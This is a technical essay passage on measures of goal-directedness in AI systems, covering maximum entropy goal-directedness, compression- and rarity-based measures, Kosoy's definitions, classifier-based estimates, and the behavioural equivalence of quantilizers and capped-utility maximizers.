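This form also matters for mild optimization because, for a known utility function, two policies with equal expected utility always get equal scores. In a single decision, ln π_β(d|s) is βE[U|d, s] minus a term that doesn't depend on the option chosen, so its average over a system's behaviour depends on the system's policy only through expected utility. In longer problems the intermediate terms cancel and the same is true. A mouse that always finds cheese on the right but only 60 per cent of the time on the left gets the same score, 0.19, as the mouse that errs equally on both sides.

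So we can't tell from a score for a known goal why a system does worse than the best possible. It may lack skill or information, or it may be a quantilizer, which is designed not to maximize.

### Scale, ties and sign

Doubling a utility function doesn't change how it ranks policies, so it shouldn't change the score. MEG passes this test because the family of most random policies stays the same and the best-fitting β halves. Maximum-entropy methods for inverse reinforcement learning, which go back to work by Brian Ziebart, fit a weighted sum of given features to the behaviour. Researchers often plug other utility functions into the same formula, however, which amounts to fixing β at 1. Doubling the utility would then raise the average log-likelihood for the faultless mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. For the mouse that errs one time in five, it would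 fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance.

MEG is never negative, because the family always includes the uniformly random policy. Its maximum is Σ ln|D|, reached when the system follows the only optimal policy. If many policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. With a constant utility function, all policies have the same expected utility, so the family contains only the uniformly random policy and every system scores zero. This removes one of the two constructions that make any policy optimal.

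The same argument covers goals that the system can't influence. In Rajcic and Søgaard's maze without cheese, every mouse scores zero for wanting cheese. They object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They are right, which is a reason to read each score next to its upper limit. An aimless mouse's score of 0 is evidence of aimlessness when there is cheese, because the limit is then 0.69, but not when there is no cheese and the limit is 0.

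Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on what counts as affecting utility. If the supposed goal is just to end up in the hole, all policies do equally well and the score is zero. But an observer who records which side the mouse falls in from could attribute a different goal to it and get a positive score.

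β can also be negative, in which case the model policy prefers worse outcomes. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that doing so badly is as unlikely to be an accident as doing so well. They add that an observer who prefers a signed measure can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. This works for one fixed utility function. Once the observer searches over goals, −U is usually a candidate as well as U, and the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann described come back.

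### Unknown goals and stepping stones

Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to shift its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer can instead test a class of utility functions, which gets the highest score of any function in it. One way to define a class is to choose a *target variable* T and include every utility function of T. If T is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases, ignoring scale: the mouse likes getting it, dislikes getting it, or doesn't care.

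Their Theorem 4.1 concerns goals that are means to other goals. Suppose that some variables S lie between the decisions D and the target T, so that once you know S, the decisions carry no further information about T. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

To prove this, take any utility function U of T and define a utility function of S that gives each value s the average utility that follows from it, Σ_t P(t|s) U(t). Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so they have the same model policies. The goal class for S therefore predicts at least as well as the class for T, and may predict better.

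In the fundraising example, S might be the sum raised and T whether the school trip goes ahead. If the sum alone determines whether the trip happens, a parent who works for the trip looks at least as goal-directed towards money as towards the trip. MacDermott and colleagues call money a *pseudo-terminal goal* in this case. The theorem means an observer doesn't have to wait for distant consequences, because a system that pursues an outcome next week must also be pursuing something tomorrow. But the score doesn't separate what the parent ultimately wants from what they need along the way.

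The condition matters for the mouse because its final square doesn't screen off its decision from the cheese, since the cheese's location affects both. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on each side half the time, so it scores 0.69 with respect to the cheese and zero with respect to its final square.

### Computing the score

The algorithms apply to Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the utility function is known, the observer only has to find the best β. The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β is the system's expected utility minus the model's. Each round of the algorithm therefore computes the soft Q-values for the current β, measures the resulting policy's expected utility, and raises β if the system's is higher.

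For the mouse with an expected utility of 0.6, steps of this size take β from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and it converges to ln 2, or about 0.69. The accuracy has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a worse local maximum. If the system is perfectly optimal, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still approaches the right value.

The observer must be able to run other policies in the system's environment, because footage of the mouse doesn't show what other policies could have achieved. An observer who has recordings of the system instead of its full policy can replace E_π with an average over the recordings. The paper calls this estimate unbiased, but it is unbiased only if β is fixed in advance. After a single trial, the best β is infinite if the mouse approached the cheese and minus infinite if it ran away, so even a mouse that chooses by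 coin toss scores 0.69. This error shrinks with more trials.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer represents it as a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. Each step raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the model does, and lowers the utility of states it visits less often. There may be many local peaks, and the search can stop at one that isn't the highest. The utility function it finds still belongs to the class, so its score is a lower bound on the true score. In large problems the observer also has to estimate the soft Q-values, which makes the bound approximate.

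### Random moves beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. On each move, wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

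The policies in their main experiment were ε-greedy, with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives each policy's score for the environment's own reward and the best score the search found among utility functions of the agent's position. This best score is a mean over several runs.

| ε | Environment's reward | Best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
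| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

As MacDermott and colleagues predicted, both scores fall almost to zero when the policy becomes more random. A nearly random policy doesn't look goal-directed towards any function of position.

The gap between the columns is more surprising, and the paper doesn't discuss it. At ε = 0.1, the policy usually makes the best move for the environment's reward, yet it scores only 2.4 for that reward and 26.1 for some other utility function. In a companion experiment that also tried wider goal regions, the fully optimal policy for the ordinary goal scored 37.8. If the two experiments are otherwise alike, a small amount of randomness cut the score from 37.8 to 2.4, a drop of more than 90%.

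This is probably because the ε-greedy agent and the soft-optimal planner make mistakes differently. An ε-greedy agent slips as often at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else, while the soft-optimal planner is less likely to make mistakes that lose more utility. Slips beside the cliff lower the agent's expected utility so much that a far more random policy can achieve the same amount, and that policy predicts the agent's other moves badly. A utility function with a smaller penalty for falling wouldn't have this problem, which is probably why the search found better predictors. The highest-scoring goal can therefore differ from the goal used to build the policy, even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

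The 37.8 also illustrates why the search over utility functions gives only a lower bound. For the same optimal policy, the search reached only 34.3 on average. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent a reward over forty squares, so the search probably missed a better utility function.

### Leaving actions out of the goal

An observer can still use R_π, which makes any deterministic policy π the only optimal one and so gives it the maximum score. The maximum-entropy planner doesn't prevent this, because with the reward ln π it reproduces any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any choice of long-run state values, exactly one reward produces both such a policy and those values. So if goals can refer to actions, every policy has a goal that predicts it as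 well as possible, and MEG measures only how far the policy is from random.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the observer restrict goals to target variables, such as the states of a Markov decision process, that exclude the system's actions. In a footnote, they mention that one could instead penalize complex utility functions, as simplicity priors do. MEG has no such penalty, so a goal that takes a million bits to describe counts as much as one that takes ten.

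Counting unknowns, as Cao and colleagues do, shows why the restriction helps. On the cleaning robot's grid, a reward for each square and move consists of 36 numbers. A policy has only 27 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must sum to 1. The observer can therefore fit any policy that leaves no move out, with nine numbers to spare. If the reward depends only on the square, the observer has just nine numbers to match 27, and usually can't. Cao and colleagues also note that if the reward must stay the same over time in a task of fixed length, there may be no reward that fits an arbitrary policy.

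The dice robot is a good test because its moves came from a four-sided die. It goes from square 2 to square 5 when it could go to square 1, and from square 4 to square 1 when it could go to square 5. No utility function over squares can rank 5 strictly above 1 and also 1 strictly above 5. An observer who keeps putting the robot on random squares will therefore find that no such goal predicts its moves perfectly.

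But suppose the robot starts in square 5 and the observer watches ten moves. The robot paces between squares 5 and 6. If square 5 is worth 2, square 6 is worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing, pacing is the only optimal behaviour. The robot can't stay in square 5, because that square has no wall to push against, so it does best by stepping to square 6 and coming straight back. The dice robot therefore scores 10 ln 4 = 13.9 nats, the highest score possible. Leaving out actions makes it harder to explain aimless behaviour as goal-directed, but only if the system visits enough situations for its choices to be inconsistent.

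MEG also doesn't penalize an observer for searching through many goals to find the best one. It takes the maximum over goals, so enlarging the goal class can raise the score but never lower it. Orseau and colleagues instead average over goals, so adding useless ones to their mixture lowers the probability it assigns to the behaviour. MEG has no such prior and relies entirely on the choice of variables to constrain the goals.

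### Which variables to use

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the choice of target variables. A language model's actions are the words it outputs, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed it is towards its own text. An observer may also miss the right variable. For example, a mouse that wants water may show no goal-directedness towards cheese. If a system follows instructions, the target variables must include the instruction, or its behaviour will seem to have no consistent aim.

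The score also depends on how detailed the goal is. Suppose the observer records the mouse's movement as one of 360 directions instead of left or right, and any of 180 directions leads to the cheese. Random guessing now has a log-likelihood of −5.89. A policy that always reaches the cheese can choose uniformly among 180 directions, so the best prediction has a log-likelihood of −5.19, and the difference is still 0.69 nats. But if the goal can also specify the exact point where the mouse ends up, a mouse that always runs to the same point scores 5.89 nats. The score rises because the goal is more detailed, even if the mouse behaves exactly as before.

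A stone can get a high score in the same way. If an observer treats it as having no options, its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. If the observer describes it as able to go left, go right or stay, and tests the goal of staying put, it gets the new maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Dennett would reply that physics predicts the stone just as well, but MEG compares the goal-based explanation only with chance. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would also get the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room warm. MacDermott and colleagues accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but MEG can put both the stone and the thermostat at the highest degree.

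Rajcic and Søgaard think this dependence on modelling supports their view that such a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. They also describe two mice that each decide where to go while watching the other. The arrows of influence then form a loop, which the causal models behind MEG don't allow. The game-theoretic models that do allow it become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer can sometimes avoid the loop by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment. That fails if the second mouse's policy would change when the first mouse's did, because MEG depends on what the first mouse would achieve with other policies.

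The conclusion is fair if "objective" means independent of any choice of variables. But the score isn't a matter of taste, because two observers who agree on the variables, the options and the environment must get the same number, much as Dennett's gamblers don't get to decide whether their bets pay.

### Where the system spends its time

MEG averages over the situations that the system's own behaviour leads to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores. For example, two robots might both head straight for the dock when they are in the east wing of a building and wander at random when they are in the west wing, differing only in that one turns east at the front door and the other turns west. The first would score as strongly goal-directed and the second as hardly goal-directed at all, though either would behave like the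 other if somebody carried it to the other wing.

The same limit affects mild optimizers. A parent who never hears of the county-wide campaign gets the same score whether or not they would have run it, because the average doesn't count choices that never come up. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring a system after deliberately changing its surroundings might separate true goals from ones that only fit the usual conditions, but they leave that extension to future work. Zachary Kenton and colleagues take this approach in their work on discovering agents.

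## Measures based on compression and on rarity

MEG relies on the observer's choice of variables to exclude contrived goals. Another way to exclude them is to penalize longer goals. This approach involves two ideas that are easy to confuse. *Compression* is the number of bits an observer saves by describing a policy with a goal and a planner instead of in some other way. *Rarity* is how few policies would do as well on the goal as the given policy. If one policy in 2ⁿ does as well, the rarity is n bits.

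The two measures give different results even on the cleaning robot's nine squares. Of the 262,144 tables, 32 are optimal for reaching the dock, which is one in 8,192, so the homing policy has a rarity of 13 bits. Its compression is zero or negative, because the table takes only 18 bits and no program for finding routes is that short. The dice policy has a rarity of 18 bits, the most possible, when measured against R_π, the contrived reward for doing whatever the policy does, because no other table does as well on that reward. There is still no compression, because R_π contains the table.

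Rarity alone ranks the contrived goal, R_π, above the dock goal, but a penalty for length reverses the order. Naming one square out of nine takes about 3.2 bits, which leaves the dock goal with 9.8 bits. The penalty for R_π cancels all 18 of its bits, which leaves it with zero.

### Short goals and long tables

An essay on the AI Alignment Forum treats compression as a sign of goal-directedness. It begins with Shah's comparison of two programs that never lose at noughts and crosses. One searches the tree of possible games, while the other looks up each move in a long list. If the winning condition changed, only the program that searches would still win.

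The essay also considers the difference in length between a table and a short goal. Both lengths are measured given the data D that describe an environment, such as the map of a maze or the rules of a game. In a reply to a comment, the author applies this to chess. A program that builds the whole game tree from D and works backwards from the wins stays the same length as the board grows, but a table needs a new entry for every position that the larger board adds.

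R_π fails this test for most policies, because it grows with the table. But a policy that always chooses action A passes easily. One commenter pointed out that this policy has an extremely short description, yet hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. The author agreed, and added that such a system does nothing to make sure it can still choose A if something interferes. Another suggestion in the comments was to exclude goals that concern only the system's own output, much as MEG leaves actions out of the target variables. The problem is that comparison with a table makes any regular behaviour look compressed, whether or not a goal explains the regularity.

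A different commenter asked which program to measure. In a system like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, the code that recognizes checkmate might take 100 bytes, the code that trains the player 50,000, and the trained network a billion. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is only about 50,000 bytes, because the measure allows a program that spends a year training the network and then runs it. One can tell little from that number about how the network picks its moves. With unlimited time, one could train a network on a googol of examples to imitate a search program, and the imitator would have nearly the same description length as the original, although it doesn't search.

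Measures based on compression also barely distinguish strong optimization from mild. The essay describes a maximizer as the best element of a ranking and a quantilizer as a random pick from the top fraction q, and notes that the difference in length is negligible. It concludes that the two have more or less the same goal and differ in how directed they are towards it. In the million-square maze, describing a robot that stops within 50 steps of its dock takes about 6 extra bits, for the number 50. That description is still almost two million bits shorter than the table, so the robot scores practically the same as one that goes all the way to the dock.

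An observer learns slightly more by compressing individual choices. Recording which of 100 fundraising plans a parent picked takes 6.6 bits if the observer doesn't know the parent's goal. If the parent always picks the plan that raises the most, knowing the goal saves all 6.6 bits. If the parent picks at random from the best ten, it saves 3.3. But it also saves 3.3 bits per choice if the parent maximizes min(U, 2,000) and breaks ties at random among the same ten plans, not counting the bits needed to describe the cap once.

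### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

A stricter test would compare the goal with the shortest program for the policy, but then the saving disappears. Suppose a system has a utility function U and a prior ζ, meaning its beliefs about the environment before it has seen anything. "The optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, so the policy's description length can't exceed K(U) + K(ζ) by more than a constant. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, first got round this by charging for computation as well as length. Under her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g > 0, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that for any policy π′:

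if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of π in an environment drawn from ζ, so the condition covers every policy that does at least as well as π. Each of these policies must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together.

Kosoy imagines a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. C is a weighted sum of five terms: the program's length, the time and memory the circuit uses, and the time and memory the program needs to build it. Times enter as logarithms, so trying every string of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. The reference prior ζ₀ gives each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−C). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the average of log(ζ₀/ζ) under ζ₀, and penalizes beliefs that differ from the reference.

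For example, suppose a machine receives number puzzles, each with a single 60-bit answer that is easy to check. U rewards correct answers and takes 200 bits to describe, mostly for the checking program. The beliefs take another 20. Assume that the simplest way to do as well, counting both program length and running time, is to try every possible answer with a 250-bit program. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit and everything else is negligible, trying 2⁶⁰ answers adds 60 bits, for a total of 310. So g can be as high as 310 − 20 − 200 = 90. Without counting time, it would be 30.

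Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially Eliezer Yudkowsky's *optimization power*, which measures in bits how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. Here the outcomes are policies, each weighted by 2^(−C). So g measures rarity, with a penalty for the complexity of the goal and the beliefs.

The penalty prevents R_π from giving a high g. The policy always does as well as itself, so g can't exceed C(π) − C(U), which is near zero for R_π because R_π and π are about equally complex. One commenter thought that this would keep g low for every goal, since a short wrapper turns R_π back into the policy. Kosoy replied that the wrapper limits g only for R_π. Other utility functions can be far simpler than the policies that pursue them, and the measure is designed to find those.

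Kosoy also says that an observer can't cheat by hiding the policy in the prior, but the definition seems to have a gap that allows this. Suppose a robot's first 600 moves were chosen by rolling a four-sided die, which gives 2 bits per move. An observer could attribute to the robot a prior ζ that puts 99.9 per cent on any departure from those moves ending all reward, and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent as ζ₀ does. Since ζ is never less than a thousandth of ζ₀, the divergence is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the list of moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, only policies that make the same 600 moves do as well, and those take about 1,200 bits to describe. If U takes 100 bits to describe, subtracting that and the divergence leaves the robot with a score of around 1,090, even though its moves were random. Swapping the two priors in the divergence would close the gap,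 because D_KL(ζ‖ζ₀) grows with the complexity of the world that the observer favours.

### The later version

Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, replaces this definition with an "algorithmic descriptive agency measure", or ADAM. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera restate it in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* as

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

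where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M is a reference machine whose Solomonoff prior supplies the beliefs. An observer who builds a list of 600 moves into M now pays for the list in K(U, M), so the trick with the die no longer works.

No computable policy can score much above its own description length. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent that maximizes expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score. Xu and Rivera say that random policies score near zero, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* only conjectures a result of this kind.

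ADAM counts program length and ignores running time, so it may give a low score to a very strong optimizer. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that explicit optimizers have short programs. A program with a precision setting n can approximate AIXI, and a few bits are enough to specify an enormous n through a fast-growing function. Such a program would optimize extremely well but have a low K. Kosoy agrees, and regards ADAM as a toy model until someone replaces K with a measure that accounts for computation.

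Kosoy hopes that, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann, a high enough score would also determine a system's goals, though this would not work for a rock. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in the neighbourhood of every possible history, including histories the policy never produces. A reader refuted the conjecture as stated by changing the utility function only after an action the agent never takes. Kosoy accepted the counterexample and suggested repairs.

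### Stopping at an easy target

To test these penalized measures on a modest target, suppose the puzzles come in different sizes, U is now the size in bits of the largest puzzle solved, and the machine stops once it has solved a 20-bit puzzle. Under Kosoy's original definition, a policy that searches only 2²⁰ answers does as well and counts as 270 bits, so the score falls from 90 to 50. If the observer attributes the capped goal min(U, 20) instead, describing the cap takes about 5 more bits and the score is 45. The definition uses the higher score, 50. A machine that could have gone on to solve a 60-bit puzzle gets the same score as one that couldn't, because the score depends on how hard it is to solve the 20-bit puzzle.

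MEG responds similarly to easy targets. In a second CliffWorld experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to up to four along each of two edges. The score for the actual reward fell as the task became easier. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares. An observer who looks for the best-scoring goal may therefore attribute to the system a more demanding goal than it has.

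*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* combines a limit on complexity with a correction for easy goals. Its goals are sets of states to reach, and each must have a shorter description than the system's program. This rules out a goal defined by simulating the system and listing the states it ends up in. Each remaining goal gets two scores. The first measures how often the system reaches the goal, with a deduction if random behaviour gets there quickly. The second measures how fast the system reaches it compared with an optimal policy. A system that goes straight to a modest target and stops gets the full speed score, since the episode ends on arrival, and loses points only if random behaviour would also reach the target quickly.

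A commenter objected that these formulas were arbitrary. Another score measures how well a goal explains the system's actions, but adding a constant to all the values changes that score without changing the preferences. The post's author came to agree with the commenter.

### Counting goals instead of policies

Rarity counts the policies that do well on one goal. Xu and Rivera count the other way and ask for how many reward functions a given policy is optimal, or nearly so. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One picks it uniformly from all deterministic policies. The other first draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, and then takes an optimal policy for those rewards. The score is

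G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy).

A uniform draw picks the homing table on the cleaning robot's grid once in 262,144 times. If one random reward function in 1,000 led to that table, it would score 262, because it would be about 262 times as likely as under the uniform draw. To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also draw *sparse* rewards, which are random on a few states or transitions and close to zero elsewhere. A policy that is more common under sparse rewards than under dense ones probably serves a few particular goals.

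R_π adds little to a policy's score under this definition. Every deterministic policy has its own R_π, and the rewards close enough to R_π to make the policy optimal are equally likely for every policy. Policies therefore differ only in how many other rewards they are optimal for. Sparse sampling makes R_π even rarer, because R_π needs a nonzero reward in every state, whereas a single reward is enough to describe a dock.

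Nobody can check every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of policies from the two sources to predict which source each policy came from. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from rewards, the estimate of G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives an estimate of 9.

The experiment used 10,000 toy environments, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action left the system where it was. Half the environments were paired with optimal policies for random rewards, and the rest with random policies. The best predictor of whether a policy served a reward was how often it stayed put, followed by how many states it could reach next. Policies that served a reward stayed put less and kept more options open. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, and neither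 could reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly across the possible policies, and making the rewards sparser didn't change that. If almost every policy is optimal for the same number of goals, G is close to 1 for all of them and can't distinguish between them.

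The clue about staying put matters for systems that stop. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, or 2.5 out of ten. A policy that heads for one target and stops there stays put in only one state, so it looks purposeful. A policy that stops at any of five good-enough states stays put in five, which could be twice the random average, so a classifier that relies on this clue would tend to call it random.

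Xu and Rivera make a related argument about myopic policies, which optimize only for the next step. Many policies take the same rewarding step and differ afterwards, so each gets only a small share of the probability. Xu and Rivera call the argument loose, but it applies equally to capped goals. Once a system has reached the cap, whatever it does next is equally good, so all the policies that reach the cap share the probability.

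### A taxi that delivers once

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a standard simulation with 500 states in which a taxi earns 20 points for delivering a passenger and loses one for most other moves. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, then trained graph neural networks to tell them apart. These classifiers rated ordinary taxi policies as dense, however long the training had lasted, although Xu and Rivera had expected them to look sparse because such policies pursue one large reward.

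Their tentative explanation is that a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can collect the same reward repeatedly. If that is right, the classifier learned to recognize repeated collection, so a system that finishes its job and stops gets a low score, however single-mindedly it did the job.

A companion post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, reports the opposite result. It placed sparse rewards only on terminal states, where an episode ends, so those policies too could collect their reward only once. Ordinary taxi policies looked sparse in this experiment, at least with fewer than about 10,000 rounds of training. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but the reversal is what one would expect if the result depends on whether the observer's examples of goals include ones that a system can complete.

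The post says the classifiers matched the researchers' intuitions, including on policies they had deliberately spoiled. In the paper, Xu and Rivera are more cautious and describe their experiments with spoiled policies as inconclusive. They altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. The ratings also didn't change when they swapped every action for a neighbouring one in a way that preserved only where the taxi stayed put. This is strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stood still.

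Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, giving feedback either on every token (a word or part of a word) or on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations ranked the one-token models as sparsest, then the ten-token models, then those with feedback on every token. The ranking was the same on a different set of problems. But feedback on fewer tokens isn't the same as a simpler goal, since all these models were learning to predict the same kind of text. Rajcic and Søgaard cite this classifier as an example of the demarcation problems they find in accounts of goal-directedness based on a system's internals.

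### Related measures from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers use description length and rarity for other purposes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring the complexity of an agent's goal by its description length, on a scale from no goal to unbounded complexity. Long goals get a high rating regardless of how much behaviour they explain. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the description length of an optimal policy and shows that, under certain assumptions, a description of the boundaries where the policy's chosen action changes is about as short. A thermostat's policy can be compressed in this way to a single temperature, without any mention of a goal.

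*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) comes closer to measuring rarity. It defines a policy's complexity as its Kullback–Leibler divergence per time step from the agent's default policy, and plots how likely the agent is to reach each goal within a given complexity budget. In its example, the default is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the budget of 1 bit per step is enough to shift the mean by about 1.2. More finely specified goals need a larger budget, and an agent can bring a distant goal within its budget by first adopting an intermediate policy as its new default.

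If the default is the base distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the best fraction q of it has a divergence of log₂(1/q) bits. The parent who picks from the best ten of 100 equally weighted plans therefore scores 3.3 bits, and a parent who always picks the single best plan scores 6.6. The score measures how far each parent departs from ordinary fundraising, but it doesn't distinguish the first parent from one who maximizes min(U, 2,000) and chooses at random among the same ten plans, since both score 3.3.

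## When a mild optimizer and a maximizer of a capped goal behave alike

In the earlier example, a parent who picks at random from the best ten of 100 fundraising plans behaves exactly like one who maximizes min(U, 2,000) and breaks ties at random. The same exact match holds for a whole family of mild optimizers. But it depends on conditions that often fail outside simple examples, and where they fail, an observer can start to tell the two systems apart.

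### Drawing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains the motive with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes its expected winnings has no reason to avoid accidentally crashing the market, because its utility function includes only money.

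A quantilizer has a utility function U, a fraction q, and a *base distribution* γ that gives each action a weight γ(a). The weights might be how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their weights add up to q, and draws one of them in proportion to its weight. It therefore takes action a with probability

P(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

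An action that straddles the boundary gets only the probability left over. If several actions tie there, they share the remainder in proportion to their base weights, following the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). With q = 1, the system imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always choosing the best action that has any base weight.

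No action has a probability above γ(a)/q. Suppose one parent in a thousand would raise money by betting the class's savings on a horse. Even if this plan ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most one time in a hundred. The same ceiling limits expected harm. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that action a does, then

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times the expected harm of someone who acts according to γ. This bound is attractive because it holds even if the designers don't know what c is, and the harms they worry about are the ones they failed to write down.

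The argument also works in reverse. For this guarantee to hold for every possible c, it must cover the case where a single action does all the harm, so the probability of each action a can be at most γ(a)/q. Under these ceilings, a system does best for U by giving the action with the highest U as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is what a quantilizer does. In this sense even a quantilizer maximizes U, and it is mild because of the constraint it works under.

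MIRI also notes that the guarantee is only as good as γ, and that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The harms and benefits of such actions may roughly cancel for someone who follows γ, but a quantilizer could keep much of the harm and lose the benefit.

### One policy with two descriptions

Suppose there are N actions with known outcomes and equal base weights, so that γ(a) = 1/N. Let qN be a whole number m, and let t be the utility of the mth best action. Assume this action is strictly better than the next best.

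The quantilizer takes each of the best m actions with probability γ(a)/q = 1/(qN) = 1/m, and never takes any other. The maximum of min(U, t) is t, and exactly those m actions reach it. A maximizer of min(U, t) that breaks ties uniformly therefore also takes each of them with probability 1/m, so it has the same policy as the quantilizer.

Two hypotheses with the same policy assign the same probability to every record of behaviour, so the Bayes factor between them stays at 1 however many choices an observer sees. If the observer starts out thinking the capped goal is twice as probable as quantilizing, the odds stay at two to one as long as the parent keeps choosing from those 100 plans.

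*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* lists the quantilizer and a rule that picks uniformly among the best options as separate examples of decision rules. When outcomes are known and the base distribution is uniform, capping the utility function turns the second rule into a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, a contributor who favours building risk-averse AI contrasts quantilizing with diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra pound counts for less, because the latter is compatible with maximizing expected utility. A cap is the extreme case of diminishing marginal utility, so this is a fair contrast between the designs, but it doesn't guarantee that they behave differently.

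*Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* describes a *satisficer* as an agent that looks for an action whose expected utility exceeds a threshold and takes the first one it finds. If a satisficing parent goes through the 100 plans in random order, with a threshold just under £2,000, the parent is equally likely to choose any of the best ten. This parent acts like the quantilizer and the maximizer without ranking the plans.

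The quantilizer and the maximizer still behave almost alike when the conditions are slightly violated. With 105 plans and q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes each of the best ten plans with probability 0.095 and the eleventh with probability 0.048. If eleven plans reach the maximizer's cap, it takes each of them with probability 0.091. An observer trying to tell the two apart therefore gains only about 0.02 bits of evidence per choice on average.

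A quantilizer's behavior also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a system names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds, first x and then y, and earns x + y, with a uniform base and q = 1/8. If it quantilizes each round separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws uniformly from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of all pairs. An observer who sees 0.6 followed by 0.95 therefore knows that the system isn't quantilizing round by round, but can't tell whether it is a quantilizer or a maximizer of a capped goal. Quantilizing each round looks like maximizing min(x, 0.875) + min(y, 0.875), and quantilizing the pair looks like maximizing min(x + y, 1.5).

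The safety guarantee differs too. Quantilizing each round separately makes some pairs 64 times as likely as they are under the base distribution, while quantilizing the pair as a whole makes no pair more than eight times as likely. This is one reason ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges.

### Twenty fundraisers

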